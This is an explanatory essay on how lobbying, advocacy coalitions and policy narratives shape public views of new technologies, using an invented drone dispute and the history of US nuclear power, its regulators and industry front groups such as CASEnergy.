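# How advocacy and lobbying shape public narratives about new technologies

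## What lobbying, advocacy and policy narratives are

New technologies usually reach the market before most people have a firm opinion of them. Companies, trade associations and campaign groups compete to persuade people what a technology is, whom it helps or harms, and what government should do about it. They have competed in this way over nuclear power, electric cars, cryptocurrency, artificial intelligence and climate policy. They do so in government offices as well as in newspapers, advertisements and elections. Political scientists who study this competition use several everyday words more narrowly than people do in conversation.

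Lobbying is a direct attempt by an organised interest to influence officials' decisions. Outside lobbying aims at the same decisions through the public, the press or voters. American lawyers call much of it "grassroots lobbying". The Congressional Research Service's *Grassroots Lobbying*, a 2008 legal analysis for Congress, describes this as messages to the public that take a position on a policy matter and contain a "call to action", such as a request to write to a senator. Advocacy covers any organised effort to win support for a cause or policy, including lobbying, lawsuits, demonstrations, advertising and research with a recommendation attached. None of these terms implies bad faith or a commercial motive, and a charity is lobbying when its staff ask a minister to change a regulation.

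### Frames, narratives, slogans and factual claims

A frame is a choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, and it suggests what the issue is about. A writer can treat delivery drones as a question of convenience, noise, jobs or privacy, and each choice makes different facts seem relevant. A policy narrative is a story about a policy issue, with a setting, characters, a plot and a recommended action. "Drones are a noise problem" is a frame, but it becomes a story only when it includes characters and events, such as an operator whose drones keep residents awake.

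Policy narratives and frames are closely related in practice. *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework* (Jones, McBeth and Shanahan, 2022) describes a study by Wolton, Crow and Heikkila of more than 5,000 state and local news articles on fracking, which found that the portrayal of characters and solutions varied substantially with the frame used.

A slogan is a short phrase meant to be repeated. It may call a frame or a story to mind, but it offers no evidence for either. A factual claim is a statement that evidence can support or refute, such as "a drone overhead is quieter than a passing van." Fact-checking can therefore test only part of a narrative. Even if every claim in it is true, people can still dispute who it presents as victim and villain.

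### The Advocacy Coalition Framework

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith devised the Advocacy Coalition Framework in the 1980s to explain policy disputes that last a decade or more. An advocacy coalition consists of organisations and individuals, inside and outside government, who share policy beliefs and coordinate over years. Coalitions operate within a policy subsystem, which is made up of the people who regularly try to influence policy on one subject in one territory, such as water in California. In a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier, 2007), Sabatier and Christopher Weible count researchers and specialist journalists among these people, along with legislators, agency officials and interest groups.

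The framework sorts beliefs into three tiers. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about human nature, liberty, equality and the proper role of government. They form largely in childhood and rarely change. Policy core beliefs apply these convictions to a whole subsystem. They cover how serious its problems are, what causes them, whose welfare counts, and whether markets or governments should have the final word. Secondary beliefs concern details such as a budget line or the rules for one locality, and people give these up more easily. In Sabatier's example, participants at Lake Tahoe disagree over whether to develop land or preserve it, but both sides might agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe.

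Coalitions last partly because their members filter information. People accept evidence that fits what they already believe and discount the rest, so opponents who read the same report end up disagreeing more. People also remember defeats better than victories. Sabatier argues that these two habits produce the "devil shift", the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are, which brings allies closer together. A shared position on the main proposal in dispute, such as a plan to allow drilling in a wildlife refuge, may do more than anything else to hold a coalition together.

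Later work suggests that alliances depend on more than shared beliefs. Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues (2025), in *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation*, narrowed more than 700 articles to 45 documents and found that access to resources and trust between members also affect whether actors coordinate. *Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2026) argues that emotional attachment can keep members in a coalition, often before their beliefs align or regardless of what they believe. Coalitions can also split. Commercial and recreational fishers in California both opposed marine reserves, but Sabatier reports that they coordinated separately because they disagreed about what was causing the problem.

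The framework leaves motives open, so researchers have to establish them case by case. This is especially hard in studies of industry campaigns, because a company's beliefs and interests usually support the same position. A carmaker that sincerely thinks an emissions rule is unworkable will give the same testimony as one that merely wants to avoid the cost. Researchers can distinguish the two motives only in cases where they would lead to different behaviour.

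### The Narrative Policy Framework

The Advocacy Coalition Framework explains who works together. The Narrative Policy Framework, which Michael Jones and Mark McBeth named in 2010, deals with the stories they tell. Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, in *The Narrative Policy Framework*, break a policy narrative into four elements:

- The setting is the context the narrator treats as relevant: laws, geography, economic conditions, evidence.
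- The characters are typically victims who suffer harm, villains who cause it and heroes who promise relief.
- The plot connects the characters to each other and to the setting over time.
- The moral is the point of the story, usually a policy solution.

A text needs only one character and some reference to a public policy to count as a policy narrative, not all four elements. Researchers often add up the elements to measure how much narrative a text contains.

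Researchers also code the strategies groups use in their narratives. One is the scope of conflict. A group that presents itself as losing tries to draw more people in by describing costs that fall on everyone and benefits that go to a few, while a group that presents itself as winning does the reverse to keep the issue contained. Another strategy is the causal story, which can present the same harm as a crime or an accident. Shanahan and colleagues borrow from the political scientist Deborah Stone, who distinguishes intentional, inadvertent, accidental and mechanical causes.

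The framework has three levels of analysis. Micro-level studies look at individuals, often through survey experiments that test how a story affects its readers. Meso-level studies look at the stories that groups and coalitions tell, mostly by coding documents, speeches and social media posts. Macro-level studies look at broad narratives embedded in cultures and institutions. *How Policy Narratives Shape Sustainability Governance* (Policy & Politics, 2026) gives a macro-level example from urban transport, where modernization, transformation and control are competing visions of a sustainable future. Most empirical studies so far are at the meso level and focus on the United States.

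*A systematic review of the Narrative Policy Framework* (Kuenzler, Stauffer and colleagues, 2025) covers 189 studies published between 2005 and 2022. The concept of characters was well developed and used consistently, while plot and belief systems were underused or conceptually ambiguous. The framework's founders had hoped to combine measuring narratives and testing hypotheses with interpreting meaning in context, but the empirical work still leans heavily towards measurement. Kuenzler and colleagues also call for closer analysis of how characters affect policy processes, and they could not establish whether policymakers or campaigners use any of this research. The literature therefore tells us more about which stories groups tell than about what those stories achieve.

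### Who has to disclose what

Whether a story can be traced to the people who pay for it depends on disclosure law, and in the United States the rules vary with the legal form the advocacy takes. Registered lobbying is the most visible form. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. Under the U.S. House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbying firm must register for a client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. Quarterly reports then list the client, the lobbyists, the issues, the chambers and agencies they approached, and the income or expenses. Lobbyists also report political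 contributions twice a year.

Much persuasion falls outside these rules. The statute's definition of "lobbying contacts", as set out in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, excludes speeches, articles, broadcasts, testimony to a congressional committee and written comments in a public proceeding. A firm that runs only grassroots campaigns does not have to register federally, however much its client pays. Congress considered closing that gap in 2007, but the Senate struck the provision from its bill. At the state level, New York and California may require reports once spending on such campaigns passes $5,000, according to *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots Grasstops and Public Affairs Campaigns*, a law firm's note to clients.

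The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, sampled 101 quarterly lobbying reports for *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026). It estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports, and that about 22 percent of reports may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' earlier government posts. The law does not require GAO to look for organisations that never registered, or to check whether the reports cover all the lobbying that took place, so the high compliance rate applies only to people who were already filing.

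Trade associations lobby under the same Act, which treats the association, not its members, as the client. A member appears in the filing only if it contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter to the lobbying and actively helps to plan, supervise or control it. Paying dues or attending a general meeting does not count as active help, so the filing can show what the association spent on lobbying without showing which members paid for it.

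A nonprofit "social welfare" organisation can hide more because it does not have to make its donors' names public, although its annual tax return shows its revenue, spending and officers. If it lobbies directly, it must register like anyone else. If it pays for election advertising, it must report the spending to the Federal Election Commission and name donors who gave for that purpose, but its other donors can stay anonymous.

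A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its spending and name every donor who gives more than $200 in a year. But a donor can be a nonprofit, and the public record then names the nonprofit without showing who funded it.

The European Union's Transparency Register defines lobbying more broadly than American law does. Under a 2021 agreement between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, it covers communication campaigns and grassroots initiatives as well as meetings. Non-commercial registrants must also name their largest contributors. An organisation that does not register mainly loses access, such as meetings with commissioners, whereas American lobbyists who break the disclosure law can face civil or criminal proceedings.

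### A worked example: drones over a town

Suppose that a company called Skylark Air wants to fly parcels over the town of Millbrook. Both the company and the town are invented. Skylark issues this statement:

> Parents in Millbrook still drive twenty minutes for a child's medicine, because a 1998 bylaw written for model aircraft keeps modern drones on the ground. Our Skylark drones can make the trip in eight. Families and shops across town will benefit, and only a handful of homes near the depot will hear them pass. The council should repeal the bylaw and leave flight safety to the national regulator.

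A residents' group, Quiet Sky Millbrook, replies:

> Since Skylark's trial flights began in March, night-shift nurses have lost sleep and children have stopped playing in their gardens. Skylark knew how loud its aircraft were and flew them anyway. Every household in town has to put up with the noise so that one company can save money on vans. Neighbours have logged 340 complaints. The council knows these streets and should refuse the permit.

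| Element | Skylark Air | Quiet Sky Millbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Access to medicine and goods | Noise at home |
| Setting | A long drive to the pharmacy; an old bylaw | Homes and gardens since the March trial |
| Victims | Parents and their children | Nurses, children, every household |
| Villain | None, unless the bylaw counts | Skylark |
| Hero | Skylark | The neighbours who log complaints |
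| Plot | An outdated rule holds back a ready remedy | A company knowingly pushes its costs onto others |
| Moral | Repeal the bylaw | Refuse the permit |
| Slogan | "Ready for lift-off" | "Our sky is not a road" |
| Claims to check | Driving and flying times; homes affected | Number of complaints; what Skylark knew |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. A coder who requires characters to be people or organisations will record no villain for Skylark, but another may record the bylaw as the villain, so research teams have two people code the same texts and compare the results. The strategies are easier to spot. Skylark says that the whole town benefits and the drawbacks are limited to a few homes, while Quiet Sky says that the drawbacks are widespread and only one firm benefits. The word "knew" presents the noise as intentional harm. If the residents had blamed an unexpected echo between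 the houses, they would have presented the same noise as an accident.

The statements also differ over who should decide. Skylark prefers the national regulator for safety and the residents prefer the council, so each side is arguing for a venue (an institution with authority over the issue) as well as an outcome. Coding the texts cannot show who paid for them. The table would look the same if a rival courier company secretly funded Quiet Sky, which would make it a front group.

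### Three questions about a campaign's effect

Suppose the council refuses the permit. Quiet Sky will probably claim credit, and Skylark may well agree, since defeat by a noisy campaign is easier to explain to investors than defeat on the merits. One would have to answer three separate questions before accepting the claim.

A researcher can check whether the campaign changed local coverage by counting how often reporters wrote about noise or repeated the group's phrases before and after the statement. Timing alone is weak evidence, because the drones themselves may have prompted the stories.

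To find out whether a message changed what people thought, researchers need a survey or an experiment that compares people who encountered it with similar people who did not. Measuring how much attention the message received is a poor substitute. In an experiment by Peterson, Zanocco and Smith-Walter, summarised by Jones and colleagues, respondents found frightening stories about COVID-19 more salient than hopeful ones, but neither kind affected how likely people were to follow official health guidelines.

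Finding out whether that changed policy requires evidence about the decision itself, from drafts, minutes, votes and interviews with councillors, and a serious look at other causes. The council may have refused the permit because its insurer objected. It could also have granted the permit after two private meetings with Skylark, even though most residents had come to agree with Quiet Sky.

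## Policy image and venue: how nuclear power lost its protected position

In the drone example, the company and the residents wanted different authorities to decide. Political scientists have closely studied this kind of dispute in the history of American nuclear power. In the 1950s, one federal agency and one congressional committee controlled nuclear policy, and most of what Americans read about reactors was favourable. By 1975, the agency was gone, and courts, state governments and rival committees were making decisions about reactors. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out to explain this reversal in "Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems" (1991).

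Their explanation uses two concepts. A policy image is how the public and officials generally understand a policy or technology, including whether they view it positively or negatively. A venue is an institution with the authority to decide, such as an agency, committee, court, state or electorate. Groups that expect to lose in one venue often look for another that is more likely to favour them, which political scientists call venue shopping.

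### How image and venue affect each other

Baumgartner and Jones begin with a stable arrangement in which most politicians leave a technology to specialists because people think it is beneficial and too technical for outsiders. The specialists usually favour the technology, and what they publish keeps its image positive. *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems* describes these close networks of agency officials, members of Congress and interest groups as highly resistant to outside influence.

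Anyone who loses inside such a network has a reason to take the dispute elsewhere, but a court or state commission needs grounds to hear it, so the losers have to redescribe the issue. A safety board treats a reactor as an engineering problem. The warm water the reactor discharges into a river makes it an environmental problem, and its effect on electricity bills makes it a problem for the state officials who regulate utilities. Once a new venue takes up the dispute, its hearings and rulings generate news. If the news is bad, nuclear power's image gets worse and more institutions have a reason to step in.

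The process can also start with a change of venue. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 to make federal agencies consider the environmental effects of their actions. This general requirement gave courts new grounds to review reactor licences while most of the public still supported nuclear power.

Because each change makes the next one more likely, Baumgartner and Jones expect long periods of stability and then rapid change. They later developed this idea into punctuated-equilibrium theory. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* explains that the theory tries to account for both small adjustments and radical departures under the same institutions. Their 1991 article, in a passage quoted in Hudson's *Subsystem collapse*, uses the phrase "subsystem collapse" for a reorganisation that lets interests unfriendly to an industry into its policymaking "in critical ways".

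### The Atomic Energy Commission's monopoly

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a technology that was then mainly military. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower described the atom's peaceful benefits to the United Nations General Assembly in a speech that became known as "Atoms for Peace". Almiron, Khozyainova and Freixes, in *Nuclear denial and the nuclear renaissance campaign*, call it the first step in a massive public relations effort to improve the image of atomic technology after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They write as critics of the industry, and the speech also had a diplomatic purpose, since Eisenhower proposed an international agency to take charge of nuclear material for peaceful use.

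A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors and made the AEC responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members mostly shared the AEC's enthusiasm, supervised its work. Electricity companies were more hesitant, partly because no insurer would cover the full cost of a major accident, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank that objects to energy subsidies in general, argues that new reactors have needed special government favour from the start. If so, the AEC's early friendliness to the industry reflected the government's effort to recruit hesitant companies as well as the industry's capture of its regulator.

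Utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers in the mid-1960s, so the AEC's decisions came to affect many more towns, rivers and state governments.

### Licensing hearings, courts and states

The AEC's procedures gave opponents their first chance to challenge nuclear power. According to a 1978 article in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the law required a formal hearing before every construction permit was issued, even if nobody objected, and an opportunity for another before an operating licence was issued. Interested parties could intervene, call witnesses and question the applicant's experts. The rules had hardly changed since the 1950s, when few people wanted to use them.

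Starting in 1969, two scientists at the AEC's own Livermore laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, testified at licensing hearings that routine releases of radioactivity could cause cancer and genetic damage. They estimated tens of thousands of extra cancer deaths a year by assuming that the whole population would receive the maximum dose the rules allowed, far more than reactors actually delivered. The AEC disputed the estimate, but in 1971 it proposed stricter limits on releases. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* describes this as a retreat. It also reports the complaint that nuclear plants put more heat into lakes and rivers because they needed about 50 percent more cooling water than fossil-fuel plants of the same capacity.

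Environmental groups took a related complaint to court. The AEC had decided that its licensing boards did not have to examine environmental effects other than radiation unless someone raised them. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. AEC* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled that the 1969 environmental law required the agency to examine those effects itself. The AEC had to rewrite its procedures and redo environmental reviews, which held up licences for many months, whatever the plant's design. Opponents won this delay on procedural grounds, without the court finding any reactor unsafe.

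Challenging nuclear power through the states was harder. Minnesota tried to impose stricter radiation limits than the AEC's on a plant at Monticello, but the courts held that federal law preempted, or overrode, the state's limits. In 1976, California's legislature barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level waste. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1983 because it accepted California's argument that the purpose was economic, since a plant without a disposal method might run up unpredictable costs or have to shut down. A state ban based on radiation safety would have failed. The two cases show how much the way an issue is described can affect who is allowed to decide it.

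Changing venue did not always help the opponents. In June 1976 California's voters rejected a much stricter ballot measure on nuclear power by about two to one.

Meanwhile the AEC was losing its reputation for expertise. In 1972 it opened more than a year of hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to stop a reactor core from melting if it loses its normal coolant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC's safety work, questioned the agency's witnesses and brought out doubts among the AEC's own researchers. Reporters could now quote AEC scientists who disagreed with each other, instead of having to choose between the agency and its critics.

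Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion went to a separate agency. Critics had argued for years that one body should not do both jobs. The change also appealed to the Nixon and Ford administrations, which wanted a single agency for energy research after the 1973 oil embargo, and to many supporters of nuclear power, who hoped that a dedicated regulator would issue licences faster. The Joint Committee lost its power over legislation in 1977.

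### Measuring the change

To trace these changes over decades, Baumgartner and Jones used published indexes. As Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, in *Studying Policy Dynamics*, recall, the earlier work measured attention with congressional hearings and the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of American magazine articles. For nuclear power the researchers examined three things:

- **Tone of coverage.** They sorted article titles by whether they were good or bad news for the industry. Favourable titles dominated the 1950s, but the balance turned against nuclear power around the end of the 1960s, about a decade before Three Mile Island.
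- **Congressional hearings.** They counted hearings, noted which committees held them and classified their tone. As more committees took an interest, the hearings became more numerous and more critical.
- **Regulatory activity.** They followed the output of the AEC and then the NRC, which grew as the agencies added and amended rules for the industry.

This evidence counts against the idea that one accident turned a contented country against nuclear power. It is weaker evidence that campaigners caused the change. The measure of tone also picks up the industry's economic troubles, because a title about a reactor running over budget counts as bad news for the industry even if no campaigner was involved. Once hearings, coverage and rules are increasing together, their timing cannot show how much each contributed to the others.

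Cohen and Lichter wrote in *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak* (1983) that as public opinion soured, government oversight became much closer, regulators grew more suspicious of the industry's proposals, and hearings multiplied.

### The interpretive packages of Gamson and Modigliani

A positive or negative tone shows little about what people thought was good or bad about reactors. William Gamson and Andre Modigliani addressed that question in "Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power" (1989). They studied television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns from 1945 to the late 1980s, focusing on moments when events such as Hiroshima, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl prompted a lot of commentary.

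They sorted this material into "interpretive packages". Each package has a central frame and the metaphors, catchphrases, examples and pictures that call it to mind. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* cites a *Time* cover after Three Mile Island, with an ominous picture of the plant and the words "Nuclear Nightmare", as an image that immediately signals runaway technology. A package is broader than a policy position, and people who share a package can disagree about what to do.

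| Package | Central idea | Where it usually leads |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Nuclear power is the next step in technological development, and opponents fear change | Build reactors |
| Energy independence | Reactors free the country from foreign oil suppliers | Build reactors |
| Devil's bargain | Nuclear power brings real benefits, at a terrible price that will come due later | Ambivalence |
| Runaway | People have released a technology they can no longer control | Fatalism or opposition |
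| Public accountability | Companies and their friends in government hide the dangers for profit | Public control or opposition |
| Not cost-effective | Reactors are a bad investment compared with the alternatives | Stop building them |
| Soft paths | Energy choices shape society, so choose small, decentralised sources and conservation | Replace reactors |

*'We Are All Harrisburg'* (Del Pero, 2015), a history of the politics of Three Mile Island, uses Gamson and Modigliani's term "progress package" for the framing of nuclear power as technological progress. This package had almost no competition until the late 1960s. People did associate the atom with destruction, but commentators usually presented the choice as one between atoms for war and atoms for peace, which favored reactors. The energy independence package gained ground with the 1973 oil embargo. By then critical packages were also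 circulating, and by the time of Three Mile Island journalists had several explanations of what an accident meant. According to Big Think, public accountability and runaway technology became the main ones, and reporters went on to look for construction flaws and poor management at other plants.

The critical packages conflict with each other in important ways. Someone who thinks reactors are a bad investment might accept cheaper ones, but a supporter of soft paths would still object because reactors keep power in the hands of large organisations. Opponents could work together to stop a plant without settling this disagreement, and a poll that measured only support for nuclear power would not reveal it.

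National media also give an incomplete record of what opponents argued. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis on their rhetoric, applies a similar method to the 34 years before the accident and finds four packages, which it names Pandora's Box, Mirage, Devil's Bargain and Mirage Two. It stresses that antinuclear rhetoric went beyond what the media reported.

Gamson and Modigliani treat media discourse and public opinion as parallel systems, and do not claim that the media told people what to think. People use the media to make sense of an issue, but they also draw on their own experience and on conversations with others, while journalists respond to what they believe the public thinks. Gamson and Modigliani use this account to interpret several puzzling poll results. Support for nuclear power was already falling before the Three Mile Island accident, by which time the progress package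 had lost its dominance. Support recovered somewhat after publicity about the accident died down. More people favoured nuclear power in general than favoured a plant in their own community, as one might expect of people who hold several packages at once. The relationship between age and support also changed after 1950, which they connect to the different discourse that each generation grew up with.

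These explanations fit the polls, but without an experiment the study cannot establish how much of the fall in support came from the coverage.

### Why accidents have such different effects

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem. Physical damage alone does not produce one. In October 1966, part of the core melted at the Fermi reactor near Detroit, but almost nobody outside the industry paid attention. Gamson and Modigliani attribute this largely to the dominance of the progress package, which left journalists with no other ready explanation of what such an accident might mean.

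At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began to malfunction. It had been operating for 12 weeks, according to Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*. A valve stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the plant released little radiation. Officials contradicted each other for days, and the governor advised pregnant women and young children near the plant to leave. *The China Syndrome*, a Hollywood film about a reactor accident, had opened less than two weeks earlier.

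The accident clearly affected regulation. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes stringent new inspection and safety protocols, new training standards for operators, and an overhaul of licensing meant to streamline it. But the politics of nuclear power changed less than one might expect. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concludes that each kind leads to a different kind of politics. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, while Three Mile Island had less concrete results.

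One reason is that television crews in Alaska could film oiled birds and blackened beaches, whereas the effects of Three Mile Island were mostly invisible and experts disputed them. The other is which groups were already organised. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, finds that focusing events can lead interest groups to mobilise, and that groups often try to expand or contain an issue afterwards. The makeup of the policy community affects what happens next. After a hurricane, there is no industry to blame and few campaigners are waiting to use the event, while after an earthquake there are at least seismologists and engineers with proposals for building codes. By 1979 two organised sides had been fighting over nuclear power for a decade, so the accident gave each of them more to argue about and won over few of the people already involved.

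Chernobyl was far more destructive. On 26 April 1986 a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned, spreading radioactive material across Europe. The American industry tried to limit the political damage by pointing out that the Soviet design lacked the heavy containment buildings of American plants. The accident had more influence on American plants that were waiting to open than on new orders, because utilities had not placed any since 1978.

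After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring emergency plans for the area around each plant, which gave state and local governments a new way to obstruct a licence. On Long Island, Suffolk County refused from 1983 to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant, saying that the area could not be evacuated safely. Lanouette, writing in the mid-1980s, listed Shoreham's completion after 12 years and $4.2 billion among the industry's few successes, but in 1989 its owner agreed to close the plant, which had never operated commercially. In Massachusetts, the governor cited Chernobyl when he refused to submit plans for the Seabrook plant, just across the border in New Hampshire. But the NRC changed its rule to let it accept a utility's own plan, and it licensed Seabrook in 1990. By then, more than a hundred reactors supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity.

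### Did opposition or cost end the orders?

American utilities had stopped ordering reactors and begun cancelling them before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the dates do not support the most common account, which blames the accident and the opponents who made use of it for ending reactor construction. Jonathan Koomey and Nate Hultman point out in an online post, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, that the last order came in 1978 and that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. In a later article, *Three Mile Island*, Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

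The main rival explanation is economic. Demand for electricity grew by about 7 percent a year from around 1960 to the early 1970s, and utilities planned for that growth to continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, it fell to around 3 percent. Utilities normally aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak demand, but Koomey puts the actual margin at 27 percent in 1974, 35 percent in 1975 and between 30 and 41 percent from then until 1984. At the time, even the industry's trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, did not mainly blame protesters. Its spokesman said utilities had "suddenly found that they were overcommitted".

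Reactors were also becoming more expensive. Manufacturers had scaled up their designs before they had much experience with smaller ones, and builders started some plants with as little as 10 percent of the design complete. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, which especially hurt plants that took years to build and earned nothing until they opened. A 1978 law also opened the market to independent power producers, whose investors, rather than customers, bore the risk of cost overruns.

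This evidence refutes the claim that Three Mile Island caused the collapse. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that opponents caused part of it, because they had been intervening in licensing since the late 1960s. A reactor might have been cancelled in 1976 because of weak demand, rules the critics had won, or both. Koomey's own list of causes includes the industry's loss of credibility, to which opponents contributed, along with a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the departure of three General Electric engineers for antinuclear groups.

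Supporters of nuclear power were already arguing in the 1970s that opposition had raised costs. Cohen's (1979) doctoral thesis sets out their case that intervention in hearings caused undue delay and that the NRC adopted unnecessarily strict standards in response to uninformed criticism. AIER similarly argues that federal standards led to "costly overdesign". The argument is partly plausible. *Calvert Cliffs* did delay licences, the AEC did tighten its limits on releases after criticism, and changing a plant halfway through construction is expensive. Koomey accepts that rules issued after Three Mile Island raised costs and delayed some plants, and that regulators may sometimes have gone too far.

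But opponents were not responsible for all the costs that regulation added. Some rules corrected real defects that Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island had exposed, and a reactor built without those corrections would have been cheaper because it was less safe. Opponents also did not cause every delay. Utilities that no longer needed the electricity as soon had reason to slow their own projects, and Koomey considers falling demand one of the most important causes of longer construction times.

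Delay and interest rates also multiply each other's effects. Suppose a utility has borrowed $1 billion for a plant and a dispute over its licence holds it up for five years. The debt grows to about $1.28 billion at 5 percent interest and about $2 billion at 15 percent. There is no correct way to divide the blame for the extra debt between the people who caused the delay and the central bank.

Protests may result from companies' decisions as well as influence them. *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019) uses protests against American nuclear plants to study how firms' choices, including cancellations, affect activism. A simple count of protests and cancellations therefore cannot show which caused which. Koomey suggests comparing construction times with growth in electricity demand state by state. Adding the number of interventions against each plant would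 make this comparison a better test of the opponents' influence.

The available evidence suggests that falling demand and rising costs are enough to explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors. Opponents had more influence on who regulated the industry, what the rules required and how much it cost to finish plants already under construction. How much they added to the final cost remains uncertain.

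France offers a partial comparison with the United States. After the 1973 oil crisis, its government adopted the Messmer Plan, a large reactor construction programme, without public or parliamentary debate, according to AI Impacts' *Nuclear power*. France had significant antinuclear protests, but a centralised state and a state-owned electricity company left protesters with few venues in which to challenge the programme. Delmas and Heiman (2001), in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, count only two French cancellations, and nuclear plants came to supply more than 75 percent of the country's electricity. They attribute the contrast with the United States to how credibly each government could commit itself to the industry. American institutions gave opponents many more opportunities to reopen a decision.

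The French programme's costs also rose. Koomey notes that France, Germany and Britain all had cost increases and delays without a comparable accident of their own. Opponents in France had little access to the decisions, so American licensing fights cannot be the whole reason reactors became more expensive. France's institutions did, however, let the government keep building as costs rose.

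## Front groups: how the nuclear industry promoted reactors as clean energy

American utilities ordered no reactors for about thirty years after 1978. By the early 2000s the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), had a good new argument for reactors, that they emit no carbon dioxide while running. But Americans had heard for decades that nuclear companies hid the dangers of their plants, so NEI was a poor messenger and the industry looked for other people to make the case. PR Watch's *Moore Spin*, a 2007 investigation by a watchdog group critical of corporate public relations, describes how one attempt went wrong in 2004, when a Texas newspaper revealed that one of NEI's public relations firms had been ghostwriting opinion columns for academics and other experts.

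### Front groups, astroturf and openly funded coalitions

A front group is an organisation that presents itself as independent while an interested party funds or directs it. Astroturf is faked support from ordinary citizens. Front groups often use astroturf, but some pose as research institutes and claim no popular following, as happened in the dispute over climate science. A company can also fake public support without founding an organisation. In 2017, actors paid about $60 each wore matching T-shirts to council hearings in New Orleans to support a gas plant that the utility Entergy wanted to build. Entergy blamed a subcontractor, and the council later fined it $5 million.

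A group can take industry money without being a front group. If a coalition's name, website and speakers make its funding clear, the audience can decide how far to discount its message. A grassroots group that accepts industry money also differs from a front group, because it has its own members and aims and could carry on without the donor, but it can still mislead people. Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club, an old environmental organisation that opposes nuclear power, took more than $25 million from the natural gas industry for its campaign against coal. The public learned of this only in 2012. The club was not a front for gas companies, but anyone weighing its case against coal had good reason to want to know about the money.

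Some groups are hard to classify as fronts. Entergy also owned the Indian Point nuclear plant near New York City and helped found the New York Affordable Reliable Electricity Alliance, which supported renewing the plant's licence. According to PR Watch, the alliance's president also ran the public relations firm that designed its website and newsletter. But the alliance publicly listed Entergy as a member, along with local businesses and unions that had no obvious stake in the plant. Entergy's spokesman called the company "just another dues-paying member" but said he did not know how much of the budget it provided.

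The budget is the first thing to check. If Entergy paid nearly all of it, the other members were probably there for show. It would also help to know who could dismiss the president, who approved public statements, and whether the alliance had ever taken a position that hurt Entergy. The answers can be found in contracts, minutes and emails, but outsiders rarely see these without a lawsuit or a leak.

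### The Clean and Safe Energy Coalition

In January 2006 the Nuclear Energy Institute signed an $8 million contract with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The work was partly meant to create a national coalition that would build on existing support for nuclear power and counter criticism in advance. The Clean and Safe Energy Coalition, or CASEnergy, launched in Washington on 24 April, two days before the twentieth anniversary of Chernobyl.

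Its co-chairs were Christine Todd Whitman, who had led the Environmental Protection Agency under George W. Bush, and Patrick Moore, an early leader of Greenpeace. Moore had left Greenpeace in 1986 and had since spent more years consulting for logging, mining, biotechnology and other companies than he had spent as an activist. Farsetta, who wrote the PR Watch investigation, reports that NEI paid both of them. Neither they nor NEI would say how much.

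Grist's *The clean and safe energy coalition tries to buy some green cred* quotes a news report of the launch in which an NEI spokesman acknowledged that the institute was providing all the money but would not disclose the budget. The organisers listed 58 companies and institutions and ten individuals as members, and Moore promised "grass-roots advocacy". When the institute's blog, NEI Nuclear Notes, announced the launch, it mentioned the co-chairs' past connections to the government and Greenpeace but not who was paying. In a comment under the post, an antinuclear campaigner called the coalition the "nuclear industry in grassroots clothing".

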